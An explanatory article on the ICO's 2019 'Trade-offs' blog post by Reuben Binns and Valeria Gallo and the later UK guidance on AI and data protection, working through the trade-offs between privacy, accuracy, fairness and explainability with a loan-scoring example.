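# Reuben Binns and Valeria Gallo on trade-offs in AI systems: the ICO's 2019 blog post and the guidance that followed

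## The ICO's AI consultation and the legal terms it relied on

On 25 July 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published "Trade-offs", a blog post by Reuben Binns and Valeria Gallo. They wrote it for organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to process information about people. These organisations have several legal duties, and meeting one can make it harder to meet another. For example, a company that gathers more data to improve its predictions also intrudes further on the people whose data it gathers. Binns and Gallo described the most notable of these conflicts and suggested how to handle them. The ICO drew on their post when it wrote its 2020 guidance on AI and data protection.

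Wired-Gov, which reprints official announcements, carries the first half of Binns and Gallo's post. Lawyers at Covington summarised the whole post in *ICO publishes blog post on AI and trade-offs between data protection principles*, published on Inside Privacy.

### The regulator and the two authors

The ICO oversaw how organisations used information about people. It issued guidance, audited and investigated organisations, and enforced freedom of information law. On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission replaced it, with the same role and powers but a board instead of a single Commissioner, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*.

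In 2019 AI was one of the ICO's top three strategic priorities. Simon McDougall, its executive director for technology policy and innovation, explained why in *A call for participation* (McDougall, 2019). He saw AI spreading through health care, recruitment and commerce. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, had also given people the right to object to profiling in some circumstances and to challenge decisions that a machine had made alone. To enforce those rights, the ICO had to be able to examine an AI system and judge whether its owner was complying. McDougall wanted a "solid methodology" for doing so, along with guidance for organisations. He also wrote that privacy and innovation had to coexist, with neither sacrificed for the other. This is in slight tension with the post published four months later, in which Binns and Gallo told organisations to expect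 their aims to conflict and to find a balance.

Binns, a computer scientist with a doctorate in web science, led the team that built the framework. He was the ICO's first postdoctoral research fellow in AI, and IAPP's *Reuben Binns named ICO's first postdoctoral research fellow in AI* describes his task as a two-year project to develop a framework for auditing algorithms. He held the post from 2018 to 2020 and is now an associate professor at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Reuben Binns*. Manchester Digital's *Working for a regulator like the ICO* is an unsigned memoir but evidently his, since the writer held the same fellowship and worked on the same project. In it, he recalls reading technical reports on AI systems that companies were developing, briefing colleagues on the risks, and running workshops where data protection officers and software engineers tried to agree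 on something feasible. He writes that those consultations proved crucial to drafting guidance.

Gallo was a technology policy adviser at the ICO. She and Binns signed several of the posts together, including the one that introduced the framework in March 2019 and *Human bias and discrimination in AI systems* (2019), published that June.

### From blog posts to guidance

McDougall opened the call for input on 18 March 2019. The ICO planned to test ideas in public on a blog, publish a formal consultation paper by January 2020 and finish by spring. About a week after the call opened, Binns and Gallo (2019), in *An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, divided the framework into two components. The first, governance and accountability, covered the measures an organisation must have in place to comply. The second covered areas where AI brings particular risks.

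When the call closed in October 2019, McDougall listed the series' eleven posts in *AI Auditing Framework Call for Input*. The first five covered what makes human review of an AI-assisted decision meaningful, the accuracy of outputs, security risks that AI makes worse, explaining decisions to the people they affect, and bias. "Trade-offs" was sixth. The last five covered attacks that extract private information from AI models, data minimisation, decisions with no human involved, impact assessments, and the exercise of individual rights. McDougall thanked Binns and Gallo for their "expertise and energy".

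The ICO (2020) opened the formal consultation slightly late, on 19 February 2020, with a draft called "Guidance on the AI auditing framework". Binns presented the draft in a webinar a week later. The ICO first asked for comments by 1 April, then moved the closing date to 1 May because of the pandemic. It received 65 responses, 48 through its survey and 17 as separate documents. The ICO counted 20 from the private sector, two from the public sector, one from the third sector, six from individuals and six from others. The sectors of the remaining 30 are unknown because of the way the ICO ran the survey. The responses are therefore a poor measure of what any one sector thought, though they are still a useful record of objections.

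The ICO published the final guidance on 30 July 2020 under a new title, "Guidance on AI and data protection". The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *New ICO guidance on AI* that the final version largely kept the draft's structure. According to the change notes in the ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection*, the ICO revised the guidance on 15 March 2023, giving fairness and statistical accuracy their own chapters.

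The ICO twice credited Binns for his work on the final guidance. In *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*, McDougall called it the culmination of two years of research and consultation by Binns and the ICO's AI team. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, named him as "one of the document's authors" in her foreword, according to the copy that Dissent (2020) posted in *UK ICO*. Both descriptions allow for other contributors and don't establish how much of the text Binns wrote. Neither Denham nor McDougall mentioned Gallo there. Because the guidance speaks for the ICO, readers can't safely take any given sentence as Binns's own opinion.

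### The legal terms, with a lender as the example

Suppose a lender uses a machine-learning model to score loan applicants. The model learns from the records of past customers who did and did not repay, and each new applicant's score is an estimate of their chance of default.

*Personal data* is information that relates to an identifiable living person. The applicant's income and payment history are personal data, and so are the records of past customers in the training set. The score is personal data too, because an inference about someone counts as information about them. The lender's legal duties therefore cover the model's outputs as well as its inputs.

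The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is responsible for compliance. A *processor* only handles the data on a controller's instructions. The ICO's *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* (2020) lists decisions that point to a controller, including where the training data comes from, what the model should predict, which features it may use and how to balance one type of error against another. These decisions carry legal responsibility, though an engineer would regard many of them as tuning. If the lender makes them, it is the controller. If it buys scores from a supplier who gives it no say over the features or the balance of errors, the supplier may be a joint controller, whatever the contract calls it.

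Under the duty of *data minimisation*, the lender may use only personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. This rules out collecting an applicant's whole browsing history on the off chance that it helps. To be adequate, the data must also be enough to support a decision about a loan, and a postcode and a date of birth alone might not be.

Under the *fairness principle*, a lender should handle personal data in ways that people would reasonably expect and should not use it in ways that harm them without justification. For example, an applicant expects a lender to look at her missed payments, but probably not at her holiday photographs. The principle overlaps with equality law, which restricts discrimination based on protected characteristics such as sex, race and age, but is separate from it. Respondents to the consultation pointed out that an organisation could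 follow the ICO's advice on fairness and still breach the Equality Act 2010, and the ICO agreed to make the boundary clearer.

A *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) is a written assessment of the risks to people, which a controller must complete before it starts any high-risk use of their data. The lender would describe what it plans to do, show that it could not achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way, rate each risk by likelihood and severity, and list the measures that reduce it. If a risk remains high despite these measures, the lender must consult the regulator before going ahead. In its draft guidance, the ICO wrote that every use of AI on personal data requires a DPIA. After respondents objected that this misread the law, the ICO changed its position to say that the "vast majority" of such systems need one, and that an organisation which decides otherwise must document how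 it reached that decision. The change makes little difference to the lender, because a score that can lead to someone being refused a loan is hard to present as low-risk.

*Risk appetite* is the level and kind of risk that an organisation has decided to accept. The phrase comes from corporate risk management. The ICO took it up because, as McDougall reported in October 2019, organisations often told the regulator that they had no appetite for data protection risk. McDougall thought this was unrealistic. Any credit-scoring model will reject some people who would have repaid, and a lender with "zero tolerance" for that might be unable to use AI. A lender that uses AI has to decide how many such errors it can defend and what it will do for the people affected.

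The lender sets the risk appetite, even though applicants bear much of the risk. The ICO partly addressed this concern in its draft guidance by describing the risks as risks to individuals' rights and freedoms, and by adding that an organisation must comply with data protection law in all cases. On that reading, risk appetite governs only choices among lawful options.

### Two senses of accuracy

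The word that causes most trouble is "accuracy", because data protection lawyers and data scientists use it for different things.

For lawyers, accuracy refers to the *accuracy principle*, the duty to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date. If a lender's file shows a missed payment that belongs to another customer of the same name, the lender has to take reasonable steps to correct or delete it. For data scientists, accuracy is how often a model's outputs match known answers, which the ICO calls *statistical accuracy*.

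Records and predictions can each be wrong when the other is right. An applicant's file may be correct in every detail, but the model gives her a poor score because people with similar files have tended to default. If she would have repaid every instalment, the prediction is wrong. Another applicant's file may wrongly include a stranger's missed payment, and the model predicts that he will default. Even if he would have defaulted, the lender has failed to keep its records correct.

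If a score is itself personal data, the legal position of a wrong score depends on whether it is presented as a fact or a guess, according to the ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). A system does not have to be 100% statistically accurate to satisfy the accuracy principle, because its outputs are often informed guesses rather than statements of fact. The lender should label them as guesses in its records and note where they came from. The applicant may ask the lender to add information that counters a mistaken inference.

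Even with labelling, the lender risks breaching the fairness principle if the scores are too unreliable for the decisions based on them. It may also fail to meet the data minimisation principle, because inferences, like other personal data, must be adequate and relevant.

Models with the same statistical accuracy can also make very different errors. If 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default, a model that approves everybody is right 900 times. Its statistical accuracy is 90%, but it is useless because it identifies none of the defaulters. Another model flags 140 people as likely defaulters and is right about 70 of them. It misses 30 defaulters and wrongly flags 70 people who would have repaid, so it also makes 100 errors and has an accuracy of 90%.

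The ICO makes the same point with a spam filter, and recommends measures that separate the types of error. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 70 out of 140, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of all positive cases that the model finds, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. Raising recall usually means flagging more people, and so refusing more who would have repaid. Which error matters more depends on how it affects the person concerned, and a formula can't decide that. A lender also rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it lacks some of the data needed to calculate these measures.

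In the July 2019 post, Binns and Gallo always used "accuracy" to mean statistical accuracy, but never used the longer term. Their examples make the meaning clear, because they concern how well a model predicts purchases or credit risk. But a data protection officer who read the heading "privacy vs accuracy" could have taken it for a conflict between privacy and the accuracy principle. In the draft guidance seven months later, the ICO reused the example about predicting purchases almost word for word, but added "statistically" before "accurate" and explained the difference.

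### What the guidance obliges anyone to do

The blog posts had no legal force; McDougall described them as a way to share early thoughts and ask for comment. The 2020 guidance carries more weight, but it is not a statutory code. In the ICO's *About this guidance*, "must" generally marks a legal requirement and "should" marks good practice. An organisation faces no penalty for ignoring the good practice if it finds another way to comply with the law.

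The ICO spelled out that convention because some respondents to the draft could not tell whether they were reading an interpretation of the law or a set of recommendations. The ICO's auditors would use the same text to assess compliance, which added to the confusion. Under the convention, the lender *must* tell customers if it is going to train a model on their data. It *should* record that its scores are informed guesses, but it may find another way to protect applicants from having those scores misread.

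Still, the guidance's "should" recommendations matter, because the ICO's auditors use the guidance as a basis for their work. Their audits can include interviews, on-site tests and, in some cases, recovering and analysing AI systems. A lender that departs from the good practice would be wise to be ready to explain why.

The guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. In October 2026 the ICO was preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and had given companies that build AI agents until 20 November to submit evidence, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. One theme of the call for evidence was who counts as the controller.

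## Which aims can conflict, and when they do

In the July 2019 post, Binns and Gallo named five pairs of aims that can conflict: privacy and accuracy, accuracy and fairness, privacy and fairness, explainability and accuracy, and explainability and security. For two of the pairs, they also described cases where the aims do not conflict. Researchers have since measured some of these trade-offs and often found that organisations give up little.

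### Privacy and accuracy

A model that learns from more data is more likely to pick up real patterns, but an organisation that uses more personal data intrudes further on people's privacy. Binns and Gallo give the example of a model that predicts what customers will buy from their past purchases. The model will tend to improve as the company adds more customers to the training data, and it may improve again if the company adds demographic details about each of them. Both changes reduce privacy, the first by including more people's data and the second by revealing a little more about everyone already in the dataset.

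The ICO stated the first premise more firmly in the draft guidance, writing that a system trained on more data will generally be more statistically accurate. Statistical accuracy also counts towards the fairness principle, so the conflict is between two legal considerations as well as between the law and a company's wish for better predictions.

The first premise usually holds, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a model's avoidable error halves each time the company quadruples its customer records, from 8 percentage points with 1,000 customers to 4 with 4,000 and 2 with 16,000. The first 3,000 extra customers improve accuracy by 4 points, or one point per 750 people. The next 12,000 improve it by 2 points, or one point per 6,000 people. The intrusion on each person is the same, but the average gain in accuracy per person is an eighth as large.

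In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) checked how often real models follow this pattern. They trained 28 learning algorithms on growing portions of 265 datasets and plotted the error each time. In about 14% of cases, the curve departed significantly from steady improvement with diminishing returns. Some of those curves kept improving, but irregularly, so more data made predictions worse in fewer than 14% of cases. The rate of significant departures was 5.3% for logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, and 45.7% for quadratic discriminant analysis, an older method.

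More data may not help if a model overfits, meaning that it learns coincidences in its training examples and then predicts badly for new people. For some models, this risk is greatest when they have just enough adjustable parameters to reproduce every training example exactly, a point that *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) calls the interpolation threshold. Extra features often add parameters, so a company that adds many details about few customers may reduce its model's accuracy as well as those customers' privacy.

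Extra features may improve a model's predictions only slightly. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 442,067 people in a US health survey to predict who had already had a heart attack. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a random person with a past heart attack above a random person without one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A model with 37 features scored 0.8430. A model with only 15, all of which people could report without a clinician, scored 0.8225. A screening service would have to decide whether a gain of 0.02 justifies asking everyone 22 more questions. If the extra questions added nothing, there would be no trade-off, because collecting unnecessary data already fails the data minimisation test.

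### Accuracy and fairness

What an organisation gives up here depends on how it defines fairness. In their June 2019 post on bias, Binns and Gallo described several definitions. *Anti-classification* bars the model from using protected characteristics and, in stricter versions, features that correlate with them (proxies). *Outcome parity* requires equal rates of approval across groups, and *error parity* requires equal rates of error. *Equal calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing for every group, so that among applicants given a 90% chance of repaying, the same share of men and women should in fact repay. Binns and Gallo warned that an organisation sometimes can't satisfy two of these definitions at once.

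For the July post, Binns and Gallo chose anti-classification. A lender removes race from its credit model, along with postcode, which can be a proxy for race. This may prevent discrimination, but the model may also lose legitimate information about job security that postcode carried. In the June post, they had already called strict anti-classification impractical, since a lender that removes every proxy may have few useful features left.

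With one threshold for everybody, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' heart-attack model detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. When the researchers deleted sex from the fitted model, the average gap fell from 12.8 points to 4.3. Some gap remained because other features still reflected much of the difference between men and women. Deleting sex also added 31 false alarms per 1,000 people who had never had a heart attack. Separate thresholds for men and women cut the gap to 1.3 points and added 16 false alarms per 1,000. In this one dataset, ignoring sex was both less fair and less accurate than taking account of it. But a British lender could not copy the better method without considering the law. Binns and Gallo had cautioned in June that separate models for men and women might themselves break discrimination law.

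In the draft guidance, the ICO replaced the postcode example with one about outcome parity, in which a lender adjusts its credit model so that men and women receive positive predictions at the same rate. The ICO warned that this could produce more errors overall.

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. A perfect predictor approves exactly those 100 people and makes no errors. If the lender must approve 50 in each group, it has to refuse 10 people in group A who would have repaid and approve 10 in group B who will default. That is 20 errors in 200 decisions, from a predictor that knew every answer. Choosing a different common number doesn't help:

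| Approved in each group | Group A: refused but would repay | Group B: approved but will default | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If the lender approves the same number *k* from each group, it makes (60 − *k*) + (*k* − 40) = 20 errors for any *k* from 40 to 60, and more outside that range. The 20 errors equal the difference between the groups' repayment figures, and the choice of *k* within the range only determines who bears them. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a general proof by Zhao and Gordon that equal approval rates force extra error whenever the groups' underlying rates differ.

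The same perfect predictor satisfies error parity because it makes no errors in either group. Real predictors make errors, but *Embracing Contradiction* also cites work by Rodolfa and colleagues, who evened out differences in error rates between groups across several public-policy tasks with virtually no loss of precision. An organisation that reports a conflict between accuracy and fairness should therefore say which definition of fairness it used. It should also ask whether its records are a reliable standard for measuring accuracy. If past discrimination shaped those records, a model can score well on accuracy by repeating that discrimination.

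Binns and Gallo described one case in which the conflict between accuracy and fairness disappears. If a model treats a minority badly because its training data includes too few of them, more data about that group can improve both. Suppose a lender's records are mostly of men, and its model is wrong about 10 in 100 men and 20 in 100 women. After the lender adds records of female borrowers, the model is wrong about only 12 in 100 women. Among 100 men and 100 women, total errors fall from 30 to 22, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2. More data would not help if the lender had unfairly refused women in the past, because the model would learn the same pattern from more records of that kind.

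Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found that using more data often made US property tax valuations both more accurate and fairer. County assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay more than their share of the tax. The researchers used 26 million sales to build two valuation models for each of 2,059 counties, one with three facts about each property and one with every fact available. In 908 counties the second model changed both accuracy and fairness significantly, and in 907 of those it improved both. The researchers then added neighbourhood data from the Census to the counties' existing assessments. Of the 238 counties with significant changes, 229 improved on both measures and nine improved on one but got worse on the other.

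These results don't carry over directly to the lender. Smith and colleagues counted a tax as fair if it was proportional to a home's value, so a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair, whereas the perfect credit model above still fails outcome parity. Most counties also started from poor assessments, which left room to improve on everything at once. Even in property tax, accuracy can rise while fairness falls. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often, and their successful appeals correct overvaluations of those homes while leaving overvaluations of cheaper homes in place.

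### Privacy and fairness

The lender that collected more records of women improved its accuracy and fairness, but those women lost some of their privacy. This is the first of two ways Binns and Gallo thought privacy and fairness could conflict. The people who lose privacy are those the system already serves worst, since theirs is the data it lacks.

The two aims can also conflict when an organisation tests a model. To find out whether the model makes more errors about one ethnic group than another, the organisation needs test data that records people's ethnicity. If it has never asked people for this sensitive information, it must either start collecting it or leave the question unanswered. Anti-classification does not avoid the problem, because a lender needs data on race to check whether postcode is acting as a proxy for it. In June, Binns and Gallo asked readers of the blog how best to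 balance the two aims.

The ICO did not give this pair a separate heading in the draft guidance. It moved the choice of whether to collect more data on a minority into the passage on statistical accuracy and discrimination, and left testing out of its list of trade-offs.

Binns had worked on the testing problem before he joined the ICO. In *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, Veale and Binns (2017) proposed three approaches for organisations that do not hold sensitive data. First, a trusted third party could store the data, check a model for discrimination and help to build fairness constraints into it. A lender would send its scores to the third party and learn its error rates by ethnicity without learning any applicant's ethnicity. Second, organisations could share knowledge on a collaborative online platform, such as which features tend to act as proxies in their field. Third,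 an organisation could form hypotheses about whom its system might be treating unfairly, using models that people can read and methods that find clusters in unlabelled data, and then test those hypotheses selectively.

The third-party approach still requires somebody to hold the sensitive data, although not the body that makes the decisions. The other two approaches need less of this data, but they produce suspicions rather than measurements. Veale and Binns themselves argued that these tools would be useful only if researchers developed them in the institutions that would use them.

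Binns later returned to the subject. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how far an organisation can protect the data it shares with outside auditors before an audit for racial bias gives wrong results. They built one model to predict which people on parole in Georgia would reoffend and another to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They measured the racial disparities in each with full data, then repeated the audit with poorer data and compared the conclusions.

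The simulated auditor had access to only the totals of right and wrong predictions for each group, individual records with the model's predictions, or individual records without predictions. In the last case, the auditor had to rebuild the model. The researchers degraded the data in five ways. They reduced the number of people, removed features, deleted values for the disadvantaged group, added random noise to the totals, and replaced real records with synthetic ones.

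Totals with added noise remained reliable unless the noise was very strong or the sample small. Small samples of individual records were riskier. In one test the parole model slightly disadvantaged Black people, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, pointed to bias against White people instead. Removing the weakest features did little harm, but removing a single important one could hide a disparity. Synthetic data did worst, leading auditors to underestimate every real disparity. One of the four generators made the models look fair whether or not they were.

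An organisation can therefore withhold a good deal without spoiling an audit if it chooses carefully what to withhold. It can't withhold everything, because someone still has to know each person's race to compare the groups. In a plain summary of the work in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) added that incomplete data is more likely to hide a serious disparity than to exaggerate it, so a worrying result deserves attention even when the data is poor.

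### Explainability and accuracy

Binns and Gallo wrote that the conflict between accuracy and explainability "may often be a false dichotomy", drawing on the interim report of ExplAIn, a joint project of the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute on explaining AI decisions. A small decision tree, which is a series of simple questions, is easy to follow. More complicated models can also be explained, though the methods are harder to apply. An organisation may therefore not have to choose between a model that predicts well and one that it can explain. Binns and Gallo expected a real conflict only with very complex systems, such as deep learning models.

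The ICO added a further reason in the draft guidance: simple models perform well in many applications, so an organisation that chooses one may lose little. It gave image recognition as a task where a complex model might be the most accurate. It then set two conditions for using a "black box" model, meaning one whose logic is hard to follow:

- The organisation has thoroughly considered the potential impacts and risks in advance, and its team has determined that the use case and the organisation's own capacities and resources support responsible design and implementation.
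- The system includes extra interpretability tools that give a level of explanation suited to the field.

Neither condition requires the organisation to try a simpler model first and show that it does worse. Recent evidence suggests that a simpler model often would not do worse. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared a transparent model, in which a reader can inspect the contribution of every feature, with nine alternatives. The transparent model scored 0.8430 and the best alternative scored 0.8440. The difference was well within the 0.005 margin that the researchers had set beforehand as negligible. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, also found no strict trade-off for data in tables. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, called that result strong evidence but noted that it covered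 only some kinds of interpretable model.

Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For tasks like the lender's, which sort people into two classes, no method was consistently best, and they found no reliable way to predict from the data which would be. A lender that wants a transparent model may have to try several. It may also need more computing time, since the methods that search for the simplest structure took much longer to train. All of this evidence concerns tables of data, such as credit files, so we can infer little from it about photographs or free text.

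The second condition has its own weakness. Billa and colleagues note that a tool that explains a complex model after training only approximates it, so its explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. A refused applicant could receive a clear and plausible reason that was not the real one.

### Explainability and security

An explanation can also disclose too much, and Binns and Gallo distinguished two kinds of leak. One exposes personal data, usually about the people whose records were used to train the model. Researchers had shown that some methods of explaining a model make it easier to infer private information about these people. In its draft guidance, the ICO linked this risk to two attacks. In *membership inference*, an attacker works out whether a certain person was in the training data, which is damaging if, say, the data covers only people who defaulted. In *model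 inversion*, the attacker reconstructs personal details from the model's outputs.

The privacy risk depends on the form of the explanation. Telling a loan applicant that two missed payments lowered her score reveals mostly her own information, but showing her the past borrower she most resembles discloses part of that person's record.

An explanation can also leak trade secrets by revealing how a company's model works. Binns and Gallo judged this risk "quite low", based on the ICO's research and its talks with organisations. They gave no figures, but the ICO was unconvinced that the risk was high even though companies have a motive to exaggerate it. Binns and Gallo allowed that in theory an organisation might have to balance a person's right to an explanation against its own right to keep trade secrets.

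The ICO kept that estimate in the draft guidance but made the surrounding advice stricter. It told organisations not to confuse commercial security with the security that data protection law requires, and to consider whether a trade-off "genuinely exists". It added that where one does, compliance with data protection law "cannot be 'traded away'". A lender worried about competitors may choose how to word its explanation, but it must still meet its legal duties to the applicant.

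## How organisations were told to weigh and record their choices

An organisation that faces one of these conflicts has to decide how far to favour each aim. Binns and Gallo thought the right balance depended on the sector, the social context and the effect on the people whose data the organisation uses, so they did not prescribe one. Their post set out steps for reaching a decision and recording the reasons, with some worked examples. The ICO kept these steps in its final guidance but removed the draft's worked example after respondents to the consultation questioned whether the mathematics was practical.

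### Steps for reaching a decision

Suppose the lender wants to add applicants' bank transactions to its credit model. This would raise the model's accuracy from 90% to 92%, but it would also show the lender where each applicant shops, worships and buys medicine.

Covington's lawyers listed five steps in their summary on Inside Privacy, and the ICO gave more detail in the draft guidance. The lender starts by identifying the conflict and assessing its effect on individuals. It should do this while designing or buying the system, when its plans are still easy to change.

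The lender then looks for technical ways to reduce the conflict. For example, it could replace individual transactions with monthly totals of income and spending. If the model is then right 91.5% of the time, the lender keeps three-quarters of the gain and no longer sees anyone's purchases. In the draft, the ICO asked organisations to consider techniques that needed a "reasonable" level of investment and effort. It changed this to "proportionate" in the final guidance, which ties that level more closely to the risk.

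Next, the lender needs clear decision criteria and lines of accountability, including a "robust, risk-based and independent approval process". The ICO added that senior managers cannot leave these matters to data scientists or engineers. Its sample controls had managers sign off the model's specification, compare several models and approve one. But the ICO did not explain what would make the approval independent. A senior manager whose targets depend on launching the model is hardly more independent than the engineer who built it, so the lender might do better with an approver from outside both the lending business and the modelling team.

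The lender should also explain the choice, where appropriate, to applicants or to the staff who review the model's outputs. In the earlier example, a model flagged 140 applicants as likely defaulters, 70 of whom would have repaid. A reviewer who knows that the lender accepted so many false alarms has good reason to examine each refusal closely.

Finally, the lender reviews the decision regularly, taking account of applicants' views and new techniques. If it can't reach an acceptable balance, it should be ready to halt the system.

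### The written record

Binns and Gallo wanted organisations to document their decisions to an "auditable standard". The ICO repeated the phrase in the draft without defining it, but listed what the record should cover. For the bank transactions, the lender might write:

| What to record | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| How it considered the risks to individuals | Transactions can reveal an applicant's health or religion. A wrong score can cost someone a loan. |
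| How it identified and assessed the trade-off | We tested three versions of the model on the same 10,000 past applications. |
| Why it adopted or rejected technical approaches | We adopted monthly totals because they keep 1.5 of the 2 points of accuracy gained. |
| What it gave priority to, and why | We put privacy ahead of the last half point. Avoiding five errors per 1,000 applicants does not justify reading everyone's purchases. |
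| How the decision fits its risk appetite | The board accepts up to 100 wrong predictions per 1,000. This version makes 85. |

An outsider could use this record to check the lender's reasoning and dispute it, for instance by arguing that the lender gave too little weight to five wrong predictions.

The ICO told organisations to record how they weighed trade-offs, and what they decided, in the DPIA, the risk assessment they complete before high-risk uses of personal data. The DPIA should describe any trade-off, such as one between statistical accuracy and data minimisation, and give the method and reasons behind the decision. It should also record the data protection officer's opinion. For complex systems, the ICO suggested keeping two versions of the DPIA, one with full technical detail and one that explains more plainly how the data leads to the outputs.

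The ICO later made part of this advice firmer. Its final guidance still used "should" for the five steps and the list of contents, but according to the ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, an organisation "must" capture its trade-offs in a DPIA where the law requires one. It must also capture them in a legitimate interests assessment if it relies on its own or someone else's legitimate interests to justify using the data. The ICO also linked the record to the legal duty to demonstrate compliance, so a lender with no record would find it hard to defend even a sensible decision.

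Kazim and Koshiyama, in *A Review of the UK-ICO's Draft Guidance on the AI Auditing Framework*, pointed out that an organisation can't say much about a model's margins of error before it has built a few models and tried them. Yet the ICO wanted the DPIA done at the earliest stages of a project, and the law requires it before any processing of personal data, which includes training. Because the ICO describes the DPIA as a "live" document, the lender can record the conflict it expects before training and add the measured results afterwards, provided it keeps the earlier entry. Kazim and Koshiyama also asked for a few completed reports or templates, so that organisations could see the minimum the ICO would accept.

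The ICO's audit toolkit gives some idea of what its auditors look for. The expectations in the ICO's *Data protection by design* include a documented method, reasons for adopting or rejecting technical approaches, regular independent review and sign-off by someone suitably senior. The toolkit also covers conflicts that Binns and Gallo had not listed, such as accuracy against speed, and human involvement against automation. An organisation that plans to automate a decision in stages should test the accuracy of each stage and have a senior person approve it.

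### When an organisation buys its system

Many organisations buy AI from a supplier that has already made most of the design choices. The ICO still held the buyer responsible for using the system lawfully. In the draft, it told buyers to evaluate the trade-offs independently as part of due diligence and to specify their requirements during procurement. In August 2019, a month after the trade-offs post, the ICO's *Data minimisation and privacy-preserving techniques in AI systems* had given one reason for such checks: data scientists do not necessarily consider data minimisation by default.

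The ICO gave the example of a tool that screens CVs. It scores promising candidates effectively but seems to need a lot of information about each of them. The employer has to ask whether it can justify collecting so much. If it can't, it should either ask the supplier to modify the tool or find another supplier.

The employer needs evidence about what the extra information adds. Suppose the tool asks for 40 details about each candidate, and the supplier agrees to run it again with only 12. If 47 of the 50 people on the original shortlist are also on the new one, the employer has little reason to collect the other 28 details. It should still check who the three missing people are, in case the shorter form puts one group at a disadvantage. If the supplier refuses to run such a test, the employer has only the supplier's claim that the extra details are useful.

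In *Response to ICO consultation on the draft AI auditing framework guidance*, McAuley, Koene and Chen (2020) told the ICO that many small firms use standard AI services on a "plug and play" basis, with very little influence over the algorithms or training data. They asked for advice on what to look for when choosing a service. They also wanted organisations to compare AI with simpler software and manual work, because many businesses assume that AI is more reliable and affordable without counting the longer-term costs of compliance, auditing and lost consumer trust.

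The ICO's final guidance is more realistic about small buyers than the draft, under which a buyer should have the authority to modify the system before and during use, directly or through the supplier. Under the final guidance, a buyer should be able either to modify the system or to switch to another supplier if using the system stops being compliant. A buyer that can't assess whether a product would comply should, as good practice, choose a different one. In the current guidance, the ICO also asks for evidence in the DPIA that the organisation considered less risky alternatives, which meets part of McAuley and colleagues' request.

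The ICO later found real cases like its CV example. Between August 2023 and May 2024, it audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, examining trade-offs among other areas. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes tools that collected far more personal information than they needed. Some suppliers had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters who used their tools, usually under vague contracts. Others gave each recruiter a tailored model that avoided collecting unnecessary information. The auditors made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. Because the companies had agreed to the audits, the findings are a poor guide to how common these problems are.

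After the audits, the ICO described the buyer's duties more specifically. When a supplier acts as a recruiter's processor, the recruiter must give it written instructions, including exactly which data fields to use, and should check periodically that the supplier follows them. The ICO (2024) also published questions for recruiters to ask before they buy.

### Comparing designs on a graph

The ICO's draft included a worked example for organisations with several designs to choose from. It suggested plotting each design on a graph, with statistical accuracy on one axis and privacy on the other, and showing the graph to the senior person who approves the system.

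An organisation can measure statistical accuracy directly, but the ICO accepted that measures of privacy would be "less exact and more indicative". These measures could reflect how much personal data the design needs, how sensitive the data is, how far it could single somebody out, how and why the organisation uses it, the risks to people's rights, and how many people the system will affect.

Suppose the lender has five designs and gives each a privacy score out of ten, where a higher score means more privacy:

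| Design | Statistical accuracy | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 2 |
| C | 91% | 6 |
| D | 85% | 8 |
| B | 70% | 9 |
| E | 84% | 5 |

C and D are each more accurate and more private than E, so the lender can discard E if these are its only two aims. The other four designs form the *production-possibility frontier*, the set of available designs where the lender can't gain on one aim without losing on the other. The graph doesn't show which of the four the lender should choose.

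The ICO thought the shape of the frontier could help organisations choose between designs. In one of its examples, the trade-offs between accuracy and privacy were less severe for C and D, in the middle of the curve, than for A and B, at the ends. The invented scores follow the same pattern, since moving from C to A gains only 3 points of accuracy and loses 4 points of privacy, while moving from D to B gains 1 point of privacy and loses 15 points of accuracy. An organisation that preferred A to B would have to justify valuing accuracy more highly, and show that its use of the data was still fair and proportionate.

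The organisation can also set a minimum for each aim. If the lender requires at least 92% accuracy and a privacy score of at least 5, no design passes. Design A is accurate enough but scores only 2 for privacy, and the other four are private enough but not accurate enough. In that situation, the ICO advised against deploying any of the systems. The lender could look for other methods or data, reformulate the problem or give up on using AI for it.

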